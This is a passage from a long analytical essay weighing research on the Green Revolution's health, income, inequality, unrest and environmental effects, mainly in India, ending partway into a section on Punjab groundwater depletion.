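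They also checked the years from 1957, before the seeds arrived. Infant deaths had followed the same trend in districts that later planted a lot of new seed as in other districts in their state, and a gap opened only in the late 1960s. Low-caste and rural children gained most, and girls gained about half as much as boys. The researchers admit they have no clean natural experiment, because a state government that favoured certain districts could have sent them seeds, roads and schools together.

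The estimated effect in India is much smaller than the global one. Von der Goltz and colleagues compare the studies by the drop in infant deaths when new seeds go from covering none of the land to covering half. Their own data imply 33 to 38 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 15 in the Indian study and about 45 in the cross-country work of Gollin and colleagues. They find it reassuring that their estimate falls between the other two, but a threefold difference matters when multiplied by 114 million births. Applying the Indian estimate to the whole developing world gives 114 million × 0.63 × 0.024, or 1.7 million deaths averted a year, with a statistical range of 0.7 to 2.7 million. Even this may be slightly too high, because the Indian study measures new seed as a share of all farmland, not only of land under staple crops.

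Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check from China in *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, a study of 65,362 rural infants born between 1954 and 1987, of whom 6.3 percent died. China bred many of its own varieties, some before the Green Revolution reached the rest of Asia. The researchers tested whether deaths fell faster in counties whose land suited wheat and maize as their province released better varieties. By 1987, infant mortality was about 0.14 percentage points lower in counties whose land was one standard deviation more suitable. The result is clear for wheat but not for maize, and it holds when they exclude the famine of 1959–61.

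The Chinese figure measures only the extra benefit in counties with better land, not the benefit to an average county, so we can't compare it directly with the much larger figures from the other studies or multiply it by the number of births. It still suggests that the effect went in the same direction in a country with a different political system and its own seeds.

Together, these studies make it likely that the seeds were preventing more than a million infant deaths a year by 2000. Three million is plausible, but six million is possible only if the most favourable estimates held nearly everywhere. These figures exclude older children and adults. Gollin and colleagues also found fewer deaths among adults, so the total at all ages was probably higher, though the evidence for adults is much thinner.

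### Did schools and clinics save the children instead?

Infant deaths also fell because mothers went to school and health services spread, and some critics think the new seeds account for little of the decline. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American group that campaigns for small farmers, argues this in *I'm sorry, but saying that the Green Revolution saved millions of lives is unscientific*. It cites a cross-country study by Smith and Haddad, who attributed 54 percent of the fall in child malnutrition between 1970 and 1995 to improvements in women's education and status. The institute also objects that harvests rising while hunger fell does not prove that one caused the other. It adds that India might have avoided starvation anyway, because its new wheat mainly replaced cheap American imports.

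The objection to before-and-after comparisons is right and counts against most versions of the billion-lives claim, but it doesn't apply to the infant studies. These studies compare places in the same country in the same year, or children of the same mother, so a general rise in schooling cannot produce their results. Schools and clinics would bias the results only if they spread fastest in the same places that were gaining new seed.

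Both teams checked whether better health care could explain the result. Von der Goltz and colleagues looked at whether places with more new seed had better access to health care, more vaccinated children or more births in clinics. They found no consistent pattern, except that mothers there made more antenatal visits in two of the three versions of the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Indian children in districts with more new seed were, if anything, slightly less likely to have been vaccinated. These checks don't support the health care explanation, but they are weaker than they sound because the surveys cover health care only around the time of the interview, often long after the older children were born.

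The shares also don't have to add up to 100 percent. A weak infant may need both enough milk and a measles vaccine to survive, so the death averted counts toward both shares. Some of the credit given to schooling may also belong to the new seeds. Earlier research that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite found that Indian families invested more in schooling where the seeds raised the returns to it.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that most of the overall decline in infant mortality had other causes. In the 37 countries, the rate fell by 10 percentage points, and the seeds account for between a quarter and a half of that if the published range is right. In India, it fell from 16.4 percent in 1960 to 6.7 percent in 2000. By the Indian estimate, planting half of all farmland with new seed would explain 1.2 points of this fall, or about an eighth, which is still a great many children's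 lives.

### Saving infants while the population grows more slowly

A technology can save millions of infants and still leave fewer people alive if births fall by more than deaths.

If a hundred women have six children each and 18 percent die in infancy, 108 of the 600 infants die and 492 survive. With higher incomes from better harvests, the death rate might fall to 10 percent and the women might choose to have 4.5 children each on average. Then 45 of 450 infants would die and 405 would survive. There would be 63 fewer deaths, but also 87 fewer surviving children.

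Only some of the 63 fewer deaths are lives saved. At the old death rate, 81 of the 450 infants would have died, so the better harvests saved 36 of them. The other 27 deaths were avoided because fewer infants were born. Von der Goltz and colleagues multiplied the change in the death rate by the number of actual births. In this example, that method would count only the 36, which is the correct number of lives saved.

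Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left the developing world with 223 million more people. If they are even roughly right, the world without the new seeds would have had more people, and more of its infants would have died. The claim that the Green Revolution saved a billion lives therefore cannot mean that a billion people are alive today who otherwise would not be.

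### Fertiliser in the water

Some of the fertiliser that farmers spread on the new varieties ran off into rivers and wells. The economists Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon asked whether this harmed infants in India. Menon describes their method in *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India*. Farmers spread fertiliser early in the growing season, so water contamination peaks in different months in the northern states, which mainly grow wheat in winter, and the southern and eastern states, which mainly grow rice in summer. Brainerd and Menon combined readings from government water-monitoring stations with three rounds of household surveys between 1992 and 2006, and compared children by month of conception.

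Children were more likely to die in infancy, especially in the first month, if the local water contained more farm chemicals in the month they were conceived. This timing fits harm in the womb, since deaths soon after birth tend to result from something that happened before birth, while later deaths more often result from infection or poor food. Children under five who had been exposed at conception were also shorter and lighter for their age. The harm was greatest among the children of poor, uneducated rural women, who do much of the work in the fields.

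The seasonal design helps separate the effects of fertiliser from those of poverty and bad government, which last all year. But how hard pregnant women work and how much food is left from the last harvest also change with the farming calendar. Comparing states with different farming seasons only partly solves this, because work and food supplies follow the local crop just as fertiliser use does.

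Wells may also have exposed people to arsenic. *Arsenic and Water*, a recent study of India, reports that access to groundwater predicts a household's exposure to arsenic better than local rice growing or fertiliser use does, especially in the Ganges plain. The study links this to the choice of irrigation technology, but its finding is about exposure and does not show how many people fell ill or died.

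### Diabetes and the change in diet

Other harms took decades to appear. In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) found that in the Indian districts where the new seeds spread most, men born after the seeds arrived had more diabetes. These districts had plenty of groundwater for irrigation. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing men born from 1966 onwards with men born earlier, in districts with and without ample groundwater.

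Sekhri and Shastry used a 2004–05 survey with about 35,000 men born between 1951 and 1981. Their appendix shows that being born after 1966 in a groundwater-rich district raised the chance of a diabetes diagnosis by 2.0 percentage points, or by 3.9 points when they compared only men from the same state and birth year.

Diet is the most likely reason. In an interview for the American Economic Association, *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024), Sekhri describes a shift from millet, barley and sorghum to white rice and wheat. After 1966, rice and wheat production in the groundwater-rich districts rose by about 134,000 tons per district relative to other districts, while production of pulses, a major source of protein in India, fell by about 12,000 tons. By 1999–2000, men in the exposed group were eating an extra 77 calories a day, mostly from carbohydrates. The rise in diabetes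 was 4.5 points larger in households that ate mainly rice.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. The exposed men were under 40 when interviewed, an age at which diabetes is fairly uncommon. After 1966, the share of farmland under new seeds rose by only 8 percentage points more in the groundwater-rich districts than elsewhere. If the seeds worked through that share alone, planting all the land with them would give diabetes to an additional 25 to 49 percent of men. Either the extra irrigation and grain mattered more than the share of land suggests, or the groundwater-rich districts were changing in other ways.

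Some of Sekhri and Shastry's checks also weaken the result. When they don't weight the sample to match the population, the effect is about half as large. In a second round of the survey, seven years later, the effect is 1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the men were older and diabetes should have been easier to detect. They find no effect among women. Sekhri suggests that women tend to develop diabetes later, after menopause, and that those surveyed may not have been old enough for an effect to appear. That could be right, but confirming it would require a later survey.

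The seeds also kept weak infants alive, and those infants may have grown into less healthy adults. A district could then have more diabetics even if the new diet made nobody ill. A worst-case test used the infant-mortality estimates of Bharadwaj and colleagues to work out how many such survivors there might be, then removed that many diabetic men from the exposed group. The effect fell to between 1.5 and 2.8 points when the men were removed at random. It fell to between 1.1 and 1.5 points when the poorest were removed, and the higher figure in that range was no longer statistically significant. Survival therefore explains at most part of the effect.

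Aditi Singh, an economist at the University of British Columbia, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Like Moscona, she compares districts by how much their climate allowed them to gain from the new seeds. In *From Blessing to Burden*, she reports that after 1966 districts with more to gain grew a narrower range of crops, with less millet and fewer lentils, and had less protein and fewer vitamins and minerals available. She also reports that people exposed to the Green Revolution in early childhood grew up shorter and had more metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and obesity that often precede diabetes and heart disease. Her design doesn't rely on groundwater, so it would be useful support for the diabetes result. But in the abstract of her 2025 thesis, *The long shadow of development and political transformations*, she repeats the findings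 on crops and nutrients and mentions only "implications for long-term health", so I would treat the findings on height and illness as provisional.

The grain may also have become less nutritious. *Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* reports that in landmark Indian varieties, over about fifty years, zinc fell by 33 percent in rice and 30 percent in wheat, and iron fell by 27 percent in rice and 19 percent in wheat. Whether people were worse off depends on what else they ate. Someone who eats 50 percent more rice, with 27 percent less iron in it, gets about 10 percent more iron from rice. But if the extra rice replaces lentils, that person may well get less iron overall.

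Some of this illness might have occurred however incomes rose. The economists Munshi, Oommen and Singh point out that diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease become more common as countries develop, even among people of normal weight. If India would have grown equally rich by other means, the seeds caused only the illness beyond what that growth would have brought. If India would have been poorer without them, they account for more of the illness and also more of the gains.

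### Can we subtract the harms from the lives saved?

Gross lives saved are the deaths that better food and higher incomes averted. Net lives saved are that number minus the deaths the same technology caused. The 3 to 6 million is a net figure, so subtracting the infants killed by fertiliser would count their deaths twice. The infant studies compare deaths from all causes in places with more and less new seed. An infant who died because of contaminated local water is therefore already counted, which lowers the estimated benefit. Bharadwaj and colleagues explicitly interpret their result as net of the harm from fertiliser. The studies don't subtract the harm from pollution that flows downstream into districts with little new seed. That pollution raises deaths in the comparison group, so the studies overestimate the seeds' benefit.

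Those figures don't include diabetes, which develops decades after the first birthday. We can compare it with infant deaths only roughly. In the groundwater-rich districts, new seed covered an extra 8 percent of the land, which by the Indian estimate averts about 2 infant deaths per 1,000 births. By Sekhri and Shastry's main estimates, the same districts had 20 to 39 extra diabetics per 1,000 men and none among women, or 10 to 20 per 1,000 people. That is five to ten cases of diabetes for each infant saved. If each case shortened a life by six years, 30 to 60 years of life would be lost for each infant saved, compared with the sixty or so years that infant might live.

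I doubt the harm was that large, because the diabetes estimate is implausible when scaled up. With the larger effect on infant mortality that von der Goltz and colleagues found, the ratio falls to two to four cases of diabetes per infant saved, and the calculation leaves out any deaths averted among older children and adults. But the calculation shows that chronic disease could be a substantial harm, and a firmer estimate would be useful.

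Such harms are easy to miss because they appear much later than the benefits. The infant deaths averted showed up within a few years of the first harvests, but the first men exposed in the womb or in early childhood were only 38 or 39 when surveyed in 2004–05. An evaluation in 1985 could have counted most of the benefit to infants up to then, but almost none of the diabetes.

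## How the gains were divided among landowners, labourers and food buyers

Infant deaths fell most among the children of farm labourers and of mothers who could not read, so some of the benefit of the new seeds reached the poor. It is harder to work out how much money reached them, because farmers who plant better seeds do not always keep the profit. If the larger harvest makes grain cheaper, people who buy food get part of the gain. Labourers may be able to ask for higher wages, and landlords for higher rents. Incidence is the final division of the gains and losses once prices, wages and rents have adjusted.

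An absolute loser is someone worse off than they would have been without the technology. A relative loser gains, but less than others do. Suppose the seeds raise a landowner's income from 10,000 rupees to 15,000 and a labourer's from 1,000 to 1,200. The labourer is a relative loser, but becomes an absolute loser if the landowner spends the profit on a tractor and the labourer's income drops to 900. Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, complained that critics of the Green Revolution often treated evidence of growing inequality as evidence of growing poverty.

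### A worked example with rice

Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of rice and sells it at $100 a tonne. Farmers with irrigated land grow a quarter of it. They adopt a seed that raises their yields by 40 percent at no extra cost. The other farmers cannot use the seed because they have no irrigation. The harvest rises by 10 percent, to 35 + 75 = 110 tonnes.

People will buy the extra rice only if the price falls. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. For staple foods the number is small, because people who already have enough rice don't want much more of it. With an elasticity of −0.5:

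new price = 100 × 1.10^(1/−0.5) = 100 × 1.10^(−2) = $82.64

The price therefore falls by about 17 percent. It might not fall at all if the country sells its rice on a large world market, or if the government buys all the rice farmers offer at a guaranteed price. The table compares the two cases.

| | Before | Price falls | Price fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of farmers with the new seed | $2,500 | $2,893 (+16%) | $3,500 (+40%) |
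| Revenue of other farmers | $7,500 | $6,198 (−17%) | $7,500 (no change) |
| What buyers pay for 100 tonnes | $10,000 | $8,264 (−17%) | $10,000 (no change) |

When the price of rice falls, buyers gain most, and farmers without water lose in absolute terms even though nothing has changed in their own fields. Farmers as a group grow more rice but earn $909 less. When the price is fixed, farmers with the new seed keep the whole gain, and the other farmers lose only relative to them.

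The early adopters' advantage also shrinks as others copy them. In this example, once farmers who used to grow about 46 percent of the crop have the seed, even the adopters earn less than before it came. If every farmer adopts it, the price nearly halves and they all earn 29 percent less than before. Each farmer still has a reason to plant it, because one who refused would earn 49 percent less than before.

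Most Asian farmers in the 1960s ate much of what they grew. In *The Green Revolution: Inducement and Distribution*, Hayami and Ruttan (1984) point out that such farmers keep part of the gain that would otherwise go to buyers. A farmer without the new seed who sells only a fifth of his rice loses 17 percent on that fifth, or about 3.5 percent of the value of his harvest. One who has to buy rice before the next harvest may gain overall. Osmani notes that poor small farmers in South Asia nearly always bought more food than they sold, so the price fall would have helped most of them.

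Labourers also gain from cheaper rice, and from extra work if the larger harvest requires more workers. But in South and South-East Asia, the farm labour force was growing by 1 to 2.5 percent a year, while the area of farmland was growing by about 1 percent or less. Hayami and Ruttan argue that population growth caused the rising rents and stagnant wages that critics blamed on the seeds. Suppose a daily wage of 3.00 rupees fell to 2.80 with the seeds but would have fallen to 2.40 without them. The seeds would have helped the labourers even though they became poorer over the period.

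### The early critics' argument

The early critics doubted that the poor would have the means to obtain the extra food. Osmani, who rejects most of their conclusions, thinks they were right to approach the matter in this way. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The new seeds need fertiliser and water, and small farmers have neither the savings nor the credit to pay for them.
2. Large farmers adopt the seeds, grow richer and buy up the small farmers' land.
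3. Landlords see how profitable farming has become, evict their tenants and farm the land themselves.
4. They buy tractors and threshing machines, and labourers lose their work.
5. The poor are left with less land, less work and less access to food, even as the country grows more of it.

### Whether small farmers could adopt the seeds and keep their land

Small farmers adopted the seeds, though how quickly is disputed. Hayami and Ruttan cite a project that studied rice farming in 36 villages across Asia. Small farmers lagged significantly behind large ones in only one village, in Andhra Pradesh, where farms were very unequal in size. On average, small farmers adopted faster. In three districts of Pakistan's Punjab in 1969–70, the new wheats covered 73 percent of the wheat land on the smallest holdings and 79 percent on those over 50 acres. Tenants planted them about as widely as owners.

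Osmani concedes more to the critics. He says that until about the mid-1970s, researchers almost always found that the adopters were mainly large and medium-scale farmers, and that small farmers caught up only later. Hayami and Ruttan saw no such lag in their project's villages, perhaps because those villages suited the new rice unusually well.

Osmani gives several reasons why small farmers caught up. They had watched their neighbours harvest good crops year after year, and the new varieties on irrigated land proved less risky than the old ones on rain-fed land. Governments expanded credit and subsidised fertiliser and water. Large farmers took most of the bank loans, but some lent the money on. In Bangladesh, more than two-thirds of formal credit soon went to informal lenders. Small farmers paid more interest than the banks charged, but they could at least buy fertiliser.

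Even a farmer who never adopted the seeds would not necessarily lose his land. Most poor families who sold land did so to raise a specific sum in an emergency. A family that needs 3,000 rupees for medical treatment must sell 0.3 acres at 10,000 rupees an acre, but only 0.2 acres if richer neighbours bid the price up to 15,000. Osmani concludes that the large farmers' new wealth should have slowed the loss of land.

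The best evidence for this comes from 14 randomly chosen villages in one district of the Indian Punjab, where the economist Shergill checked official records of land sales by interviewing buyers and sellers. The amount of land sold rose by 7.9 percent a year before 1966–67 and fell by 1.1 percent a year afterwards, although land prices rose faster than before. Similarly, in a survey in Bangladesh, small farmers sold about 2 percent of their land in villages with the new technology and 5 percent in villages without it.

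Punjab is a favourable case, since the seeds spread further there than almost anywhere else and population growth slowed. Other differences between the Bangladeshi villages could explain the contrast between them. But the critics offered no comparable evidence that the seeds drove small farmers to sell their land, and the price argument is a good reason to doubt it.

### Tenants

Landlords evicted many tenants in India and Sri Lanka. Osmani argues that the new seeds were rarely the reason, because a landlord who kept his tenant also got a share of the larger harvest. He would gain from evicting the tenant only if he could earn more by hiring labourers instead.

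A tenant keeps part of the crop, so he has more reason to work carefully unsupervised than a labourer on a daily wage. The new varieties needed more careful work, such as transplanting seedlings in lines, weeding, and applying fertiliser and water at the right time, so they should have made tenants more attractive to landlords. Tractors make tenants less attractive, because one driver is easier to supervise than a gang of labourers.

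In Bangladesh, where there were few tractors, 35 percent of farmers growing the new rice in the main season rented some land, compared with 16 percent of those growing traditional rice. This fits the argument, but farmers who were short of land may have been keener both to rent and to try the new seeds. In Punjab and Haryana, which had many tractors, most evictions came before the seeds, when landlords took their land back because they feared laws meant to protect tenants. Later, large farmers there began renting land from small ones to make full use of their machines.

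Osmani calls South Asian data on tenancy notoriously unreliable. The evidence suggests that the seeds did not cause mass evictions, but it is too weak to show that tenants generally prospered.

### Tractors and the demand for labour

The new seeds needed more work when farmers did not use tractors. In Bangladesh they raised the labour needed per acre by as much as 40 to 50 percent, and hired labour increased more than family labour. Many of the extra jobs came at busy times, when farmers' families were already working as hard as they could.

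Total work could rise even when farms used tractors. Hayami and Ruttan give figures for rice farms in Laguna, the Philippine province where IRRI is based. Between 1966 and 1975, the share of farms using the new varieties rose from zero to 94 percent, and the share using tractors rose from 26 to 90 percent. Preparing a hectare of land took 19 days of labour in 1966 and 9 in 1975. But weeding rose from 14 days to 31, and total labour rose from 88 days to 106.

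The results were less encouraging in northern India. In Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, the three most mechanised states, farmers used less labour per hectare than before. Total farm work still rose, because irrigation let them grow more crops in a year. Osmani admits that by the 1980s larger harvests in Punjab and Haryana were creating few new jobs.

The new seeds may not be to blame for the tractors that critics object to. In the Asian villages that Hayami and Ruttan describe, large farmers began buying tractors before the new varieties arrived, and did not buy them faster afterwards. Governments had made tractors cheap with low-interest loans and favourable exchange rates. In Sri Lanka, tractors already ploughed 36 percent of the main season's rice land in 1961–62, at least ten years before the new seeds. A Marxist agriculture minister had promoted them as a step towards collective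 farms. Mechanisation may have reduced the demand for hired labour there, so tractors probably left some Sri Lankan labourers worse off in absolute terms, but the country could have adopted the seeds without the tractors.

### Wages and schooling

Economists who studied wages in Punjab reached opposite conclusions, partly because they chose different years. Pranab Bardhan compared national surveys from 1964–65 and 1974–75 and found that farm labourers' real wages and employment had fallen. But 1974–75 was a year of drought and high inflation. Osmani cites another series in which wages, adjusted for prices, averaged 2.67 rupees a day from 1961–62 to 1968–69 and 3.39 from 1969–70 to 1973–74. They then fell to 2.54 in 1974–75 and took a couple of years to recover.

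The economist Sudipto Mundle used the same surveys as Bardhan and estimated that income per person in labourers' households was about 50 percent higher in 1974–75 than ten years earlier. For income to rise that much while wage income fell, other earnings would have had to grow a great deal, which is a reason for some caution about the estimate.

Comparing Punjab with other states is more persuasive than comparing any two years. Real wages rose in Punjab while they stagnated or fell in most states that had planted little of the new seed. Labourers who moved to Punjab from Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh earned more than they could at home, but their arrival kept Punjab's wages from rising further. Wages in Punjab alone therefore understate what labourers gained.

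*Agricultural Development, Industrialization and Rural Inequality* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 2003) has a broader sample and a better design. It uses repeated surveys of the same Indian villages and households between 1968 and 1999 to compare places where yields of the new varieties grew at different rates. Better yields raised wages and incomes, and so reduced poverty, but they also widened the gap between rich and poor households in the same area. A landless family gains only if wages rise, while a family with land also gains from its land.

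New factories narrowed that gap. Factory employment in or near Indian villages grew tenfold from the early 1980s, and between 1982 and 1999 it accounted for twice as much of the growth in rural wages as better yields did. The factories tended to open where wages were low, which fits Moscona's finding that manufacturing grew more slowly in the districts with the best new harvests. The wage comparison leaves out the first fifteen years of the Green Revolution, so it can't show that factories mattered more over the whole period.

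Higher family income also did not guarantee that a labourer's children would benefit. In *The Consequences of the Agricultural Productivity Growth for Rural Landless Households*, a lecture based on Indian survey data, Rosenzweig reports that where people expected farm productivity to rise, landowning families sent their children to school for longer, while landless families sent theirs for less time. Part of the reason was that landless children took over field work that landowners' children had stopped doing.

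The government built more schools in these areas, and having a school nearby helped landless children most, but this offset only part of their loss of schooling. Landless children also got less schooling because they could expect little return from it, since few jobs outside farming rewarded it. The lecture describes the early stages of the Green Revolution, and the loss may have faded later. It was still an absolute loss for these children, even if their parents were earning more. The loss does not show up in average literacy, which rose in the districts that Moscona studied.

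### Four decades in the villages of Tamil Nadu

Studies of a group of villages in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, show how these changes combined in a single place in much more detail than national surveys do. A team led by the Cambridge geographer B. H. Farmer chose 11 villages at random from 989 in North Arcot, a dry district where most farmers owned small plots and grew irrigated rice or rain-fed groundnuts. Other teams went back repeatedly until 2014. *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (Harriss-White, 2019) reviews the results, including those from Harriss-White's own work there from the first round onwards.

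In 1973–74, the critics' account fitted these villages well. Farmers had planted the new rice on only 13 percent of the rice land, a third of the share given in official statistics. The adopters were mostly those with larger farms, who had cash, pumps and fertiliser. Both they and their labourers had gained, but the adopters gained about twice as much.

Ten years later, the new varieties covered 90 percent of the rice land and small farmers had caught up. Incomes had risen by 125 percent for landless labourers, 90 percent for small rice farmers, 55 percent for households outside farming, and only 18 percent for farmers who grew no rice. Researchers at the time called the last two groups the "new rural poor", although both had higher incomes than before.

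The labourers' progress looks less impressive when measured by food consumption, because they fell behind small farmers. Between the first survey and 1983–84, landless labourers went from eating about 1,430 calories a day per person to about 2,150, while small farmers went from about 1,390 to about 2,610. A separate study of two villages in 1984 found more hunger. More than half of the poor households with young children were eating less than even a low estimate of what they needed.

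It is uncertain how much of the labourers' gain came from the seeds. These figures compare the same villages before and after the new rice arrived, with no similar villages that lacked it. The average farm's demand for hired labour fell by 25 percent over the decade. Harriss-White argues that if farm wages rose, it was because men were finding work elsewhere, for example in weaving, trade or nearby towns. Farmers' spending created some of these jobs, as did state employment schemes and demand from the rest of India.

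Dalits (castes once treated as untouchable) and women of all castes were mostly unable to leave casual farm work. In the villages, women's wages were about 40 percent below men's.

The gains later slowed. When researchers returned in 1993–94, growing a tonne of the new rice cost 63 percent more than in 1973, after inflation. The water table was falling, and small farmers had gone into debt to deepen their wells. In the three villages the team studied closely, 70 to 80 percent of households worked as farm labourers and had at most an acre of land. The richest 15 percent owned most of the assets and received 85 percent of formal credit. Banks generally lent readily only to farmers with about five acres or more.

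In those three villages, the share of households without land doubled in the fifteen years to 2009. This resembles what the critics predicted, though it came thirty years later than they expected, and the seeds of the 1960s can't explain all of it. Some of the families who sold their plots were silk weavers who could not combine weaving with farming. By then farmers were also using more machines and newer rice varieties that needed less labour. However, the wells that families borrowed to deepen were part of the same package as the seeds.

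### Why middling farms fell behind

High-yielding varieties work as well in a small field as in a large one, and their defenders often cited this as proof that the technology did not favour the rich. But a tractor or a deep well pays for itself only if the farmer has enough land. This difference may explain how farms of different sizes fared over the following decades.

Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed more than 5,000 Indian farm households through surveys in 1971, 1982 and 1999. In the first two, smaller farms earned more per acre than larger ones. By 1999, the largest farms had recovered, and both small and large farms were doing better than those in the middle. Farms of around two hectares did worst, according to a summary of the research by the economist Batabyal (2025), in *Did the Green Revolution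 Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*

Chandio and Bevis then compared districts in the same state and year, and found that mid-sized farms were at a greater disadvantage where farmers had planted more of the new varieties. In those districts, large farms had also hired more labour and acquired more machinery than mid-sized ones. This comparison is much better evidence than a national trend, but a district that received more seed may also have received more roads or electricity, which would help large farms to mechanise.

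A later paper, *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 2017), attributes the pattern to the cost of hiring labour and the scale that machines need. A family with half a hectare can do nearly all the work itself. With two hectares it has to find and pay labourers, but it has too little land to make good use of large machines. A ten-hectare farm has enough land to use them well.

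Owners of mid-sized farms are relative losers in this comparison. Revenue per acre could have risen on farms of every size, but least on theirs. High revenue per acre also does not make a small farmer rich. A farmer who earns $500 an acre from two acres has $1,000, while one who earns $400 an acre from forty acres has $16,000.

Chandio and Bevis cautiously suggest that farms of less than one hectare may have become less likely to grow into medium-sized ones where the new varieties spread most. Their sample of farm households is poorly suited to finding families who gave up farming. If they are right, the smallest farmers earned more from their land but found it harder to get more of it. This would fit Osmani's account of rising land prices, which help families that must sell land but make it harder for others to buy.

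### Banditry and unrest

People who gain less than others may not accept this peacefully. In the late 1960s, high-caste landlords in Thanjavur, a rice district in southern India, massacred Dalit labourers after a campaign for higher wages. In Naxalbari, in West Bengal, landless villagers rose against their landlords and began a Maoist insurgency. *Asian Drama Revisited*, an article in the journal *Humanity*, links such violence to the areas that gained most from the new seeds and chemicals. The link is plausible for Thanjavur, where the labourers wanted a share of bumper harvests, but weak for Naxalbari, where the uprising began in 1967, only a year after India first imported the new seeds in bulk.

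In *Weapons of the Weak* (2021), the political scientist Aditya Dasgupta combined crime records with estimates of how much high-yielding seed each Indian district planted over time. Dacoity, or armed robbery by gangs, increased as the seeds spread, but left-wing parties did not gain votes as a result. He concluded that the rural poor turned to violence as a substitute for redistribution through elections.

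In a later version, *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest*, Dasgupta reports that the rise in banditry was concentrated in districts that had been under *zamindari* tenure. Under this colonial system, landlords collected taxes for the British from the people who farmed the land. He suggests that labourers in these districts received less of the gain from better harvests as wages.

Areas once under landlord tenure still have unusually unequal landholdings. *Land Inequality in India* (Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik, 2026) used data from 270,000 villages to compare neighbouring villages on either side of old tenure borders. The Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 if every household owns the same amount and 100 if one household owns everything, was 3 to 4 points higher on the landlord side. The data come from a single period, so they cannot show whether the seeds made land ownership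 more unequal.

Dasgupta's results could have a simpler explanation. A district with better harvests has more to steal, and in landlord districts the new wealth may have been concentrated in a few houses that gangs could easily pick out. Robberies could then have increased without anyone becoming angrier about inequality. Dasgupta offers the weaker effect on wages only as a plausible explanation.

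Bhattacharya (2025) compared Indian districts that had a lot of irrigation before the seeds arrived with districts that had little, and found suggestive evidence that religious riots increased in the irrigated districts afterwards. She argues that mechanisation reduced demand for labour, so people had less to lose by rioting. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence that demand for hired labour generally rose, though it could be true of particular districts or seasons.

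More direct evidence comes from Brazil, where *The Green Revolution is Not Always Bloodless* (2024) reports that landless people occupied more farms in municipalities with more tractors. The researchers also used how rugged the land was to predict where tractors would spread, because tractors are less useful on steep ground. This makes it less likely that the result reflects unrest or local politics affecting where farmers bought tractors, although rugged areas also differ from flat ones in other ways.

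Dasgupta thinks his findings offer lessons for artificial intelligence and robots, which have revived an old concern that machines will enrich some classes at the expense of others. The difference between types of district is the most useful part of the comparison. If he is right, the same technology led to more violence in some districts than in others because local institutions determined how much of the gain reached workers.

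### Who became poorer and who only fell behind

The farmers most likely to end up worse off in absolute terms were those who could not use the new seeds but sold most of their harvest in the same markets as farmers who could. They correspond to the farmers without water in the worked example, and many lived in regions without irrigation. Their number is unknown, and none of these studies followed such farmers and compared their incomes with what they would have earned at the old prices. The Tamil Nadu farmers who gained only 18 percent are a poor guide to how this group fared, because they grew no rice to sell and benefited if it became cheaper.

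Where governments held grain prices up, farmers on dry land lost less, but food buyers also gained less. The poor in dry regions could benefit by buying cheaper grain or travelling to Punjab to work on the harvest. A landless family in Bihar may therefore have gained from the seeds while a farmer with ten dry acres in the same village lost.

Most landless labourers in the irrigated regions seem to have been losers relative to landowners. Their wages rose where the seeds spread, but landowners gained more. Labourers who lost their jobs to tractors, and tenants whose landlords evicted them to use tractors, could have ended up worse off than before. Landless children who left school to work were also worse off. An average for all labourers does not show how many such people there were. For example, if nine families each gain 150 rupees a year and one loses 100, the average gain is 125 rupees.

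The effect on overall poverty is also unclear. Osmani admits that before the 1980s, after more than a decade of new seeds, there was no sign that South Asia's massive poverty was shrinking. The development economists Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst called this a mystery, because each group of poor people seemed to have gained when they looked at it separately.

Lipton and Longhurst suggested that the labour market had cancelled out labourers' gains. For example, employers could pay lower wages when food became cheaper. Osmani doubts this and instead blames population growth, which divided the land into smaller plots and increased the number of people looking for work. If he is right, poverty would have grown much worse without the seeds, whereas Lipton and Longhurst's explanation implies that the seeds helped labourers much less than one would expect from the extra work. Wages rose in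 Punjab but not in most of the states that planted little of the new seed, which favours Osmani. But Punjab was unusual in South Asia because its harvests grew far faster than its population.

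## Damage to water and soil, and land spared from farming

Punjab's harvests grew so fast partly because its farmers pumped more water out of the ground than rain and canals put back. A farmer who does this keeps all the extra rice, but the falling water table raises his neighbours' costs. Economists call this an external cost, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision or sale that caused it.

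*Green Revolution* (Pingali, 2012) reviewed evidence that farmers who adopted the new seeds sometimes used too much fertiliser, pesticide and irrigation water. How much the seeds are to blame depends on why farmers did this. If a subsidy makes fertiliser so cheap that a wheat farmer spreads 150 kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare where 100 would give almost the same harvest, the subsidy is responsible for the runoff from the extra 50 kilograms.

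Any way of growing that much wheat would have caused some of the runoff from the other 100. The new short varieties turned nitrogen into grain more efficiently than tall ones, so they needed less fertiliser for a given harvest. But they also made much larger doses worth buying, which added to pollution.

### Groundwater in Punjab

Wheat grows in Punjab's cool winter and needs only a few waterings. The new varieties ripened early enough for farmers to grow rice in the same field after the wheat harvest, and rice needs far more water. Farmers transplant the seedlings into wet, churned soil and keep the field flooded. Because the region is semi-arid and planting often begins before the monsoon, rain alone can't keep the fields under water, so farmers pump groundwater. According to *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* (2025), rice covered 87 percent of Punjab's farmland in the 2022–23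 monsoon season, and 73 percent of the state's irrigation water came from aquifers.

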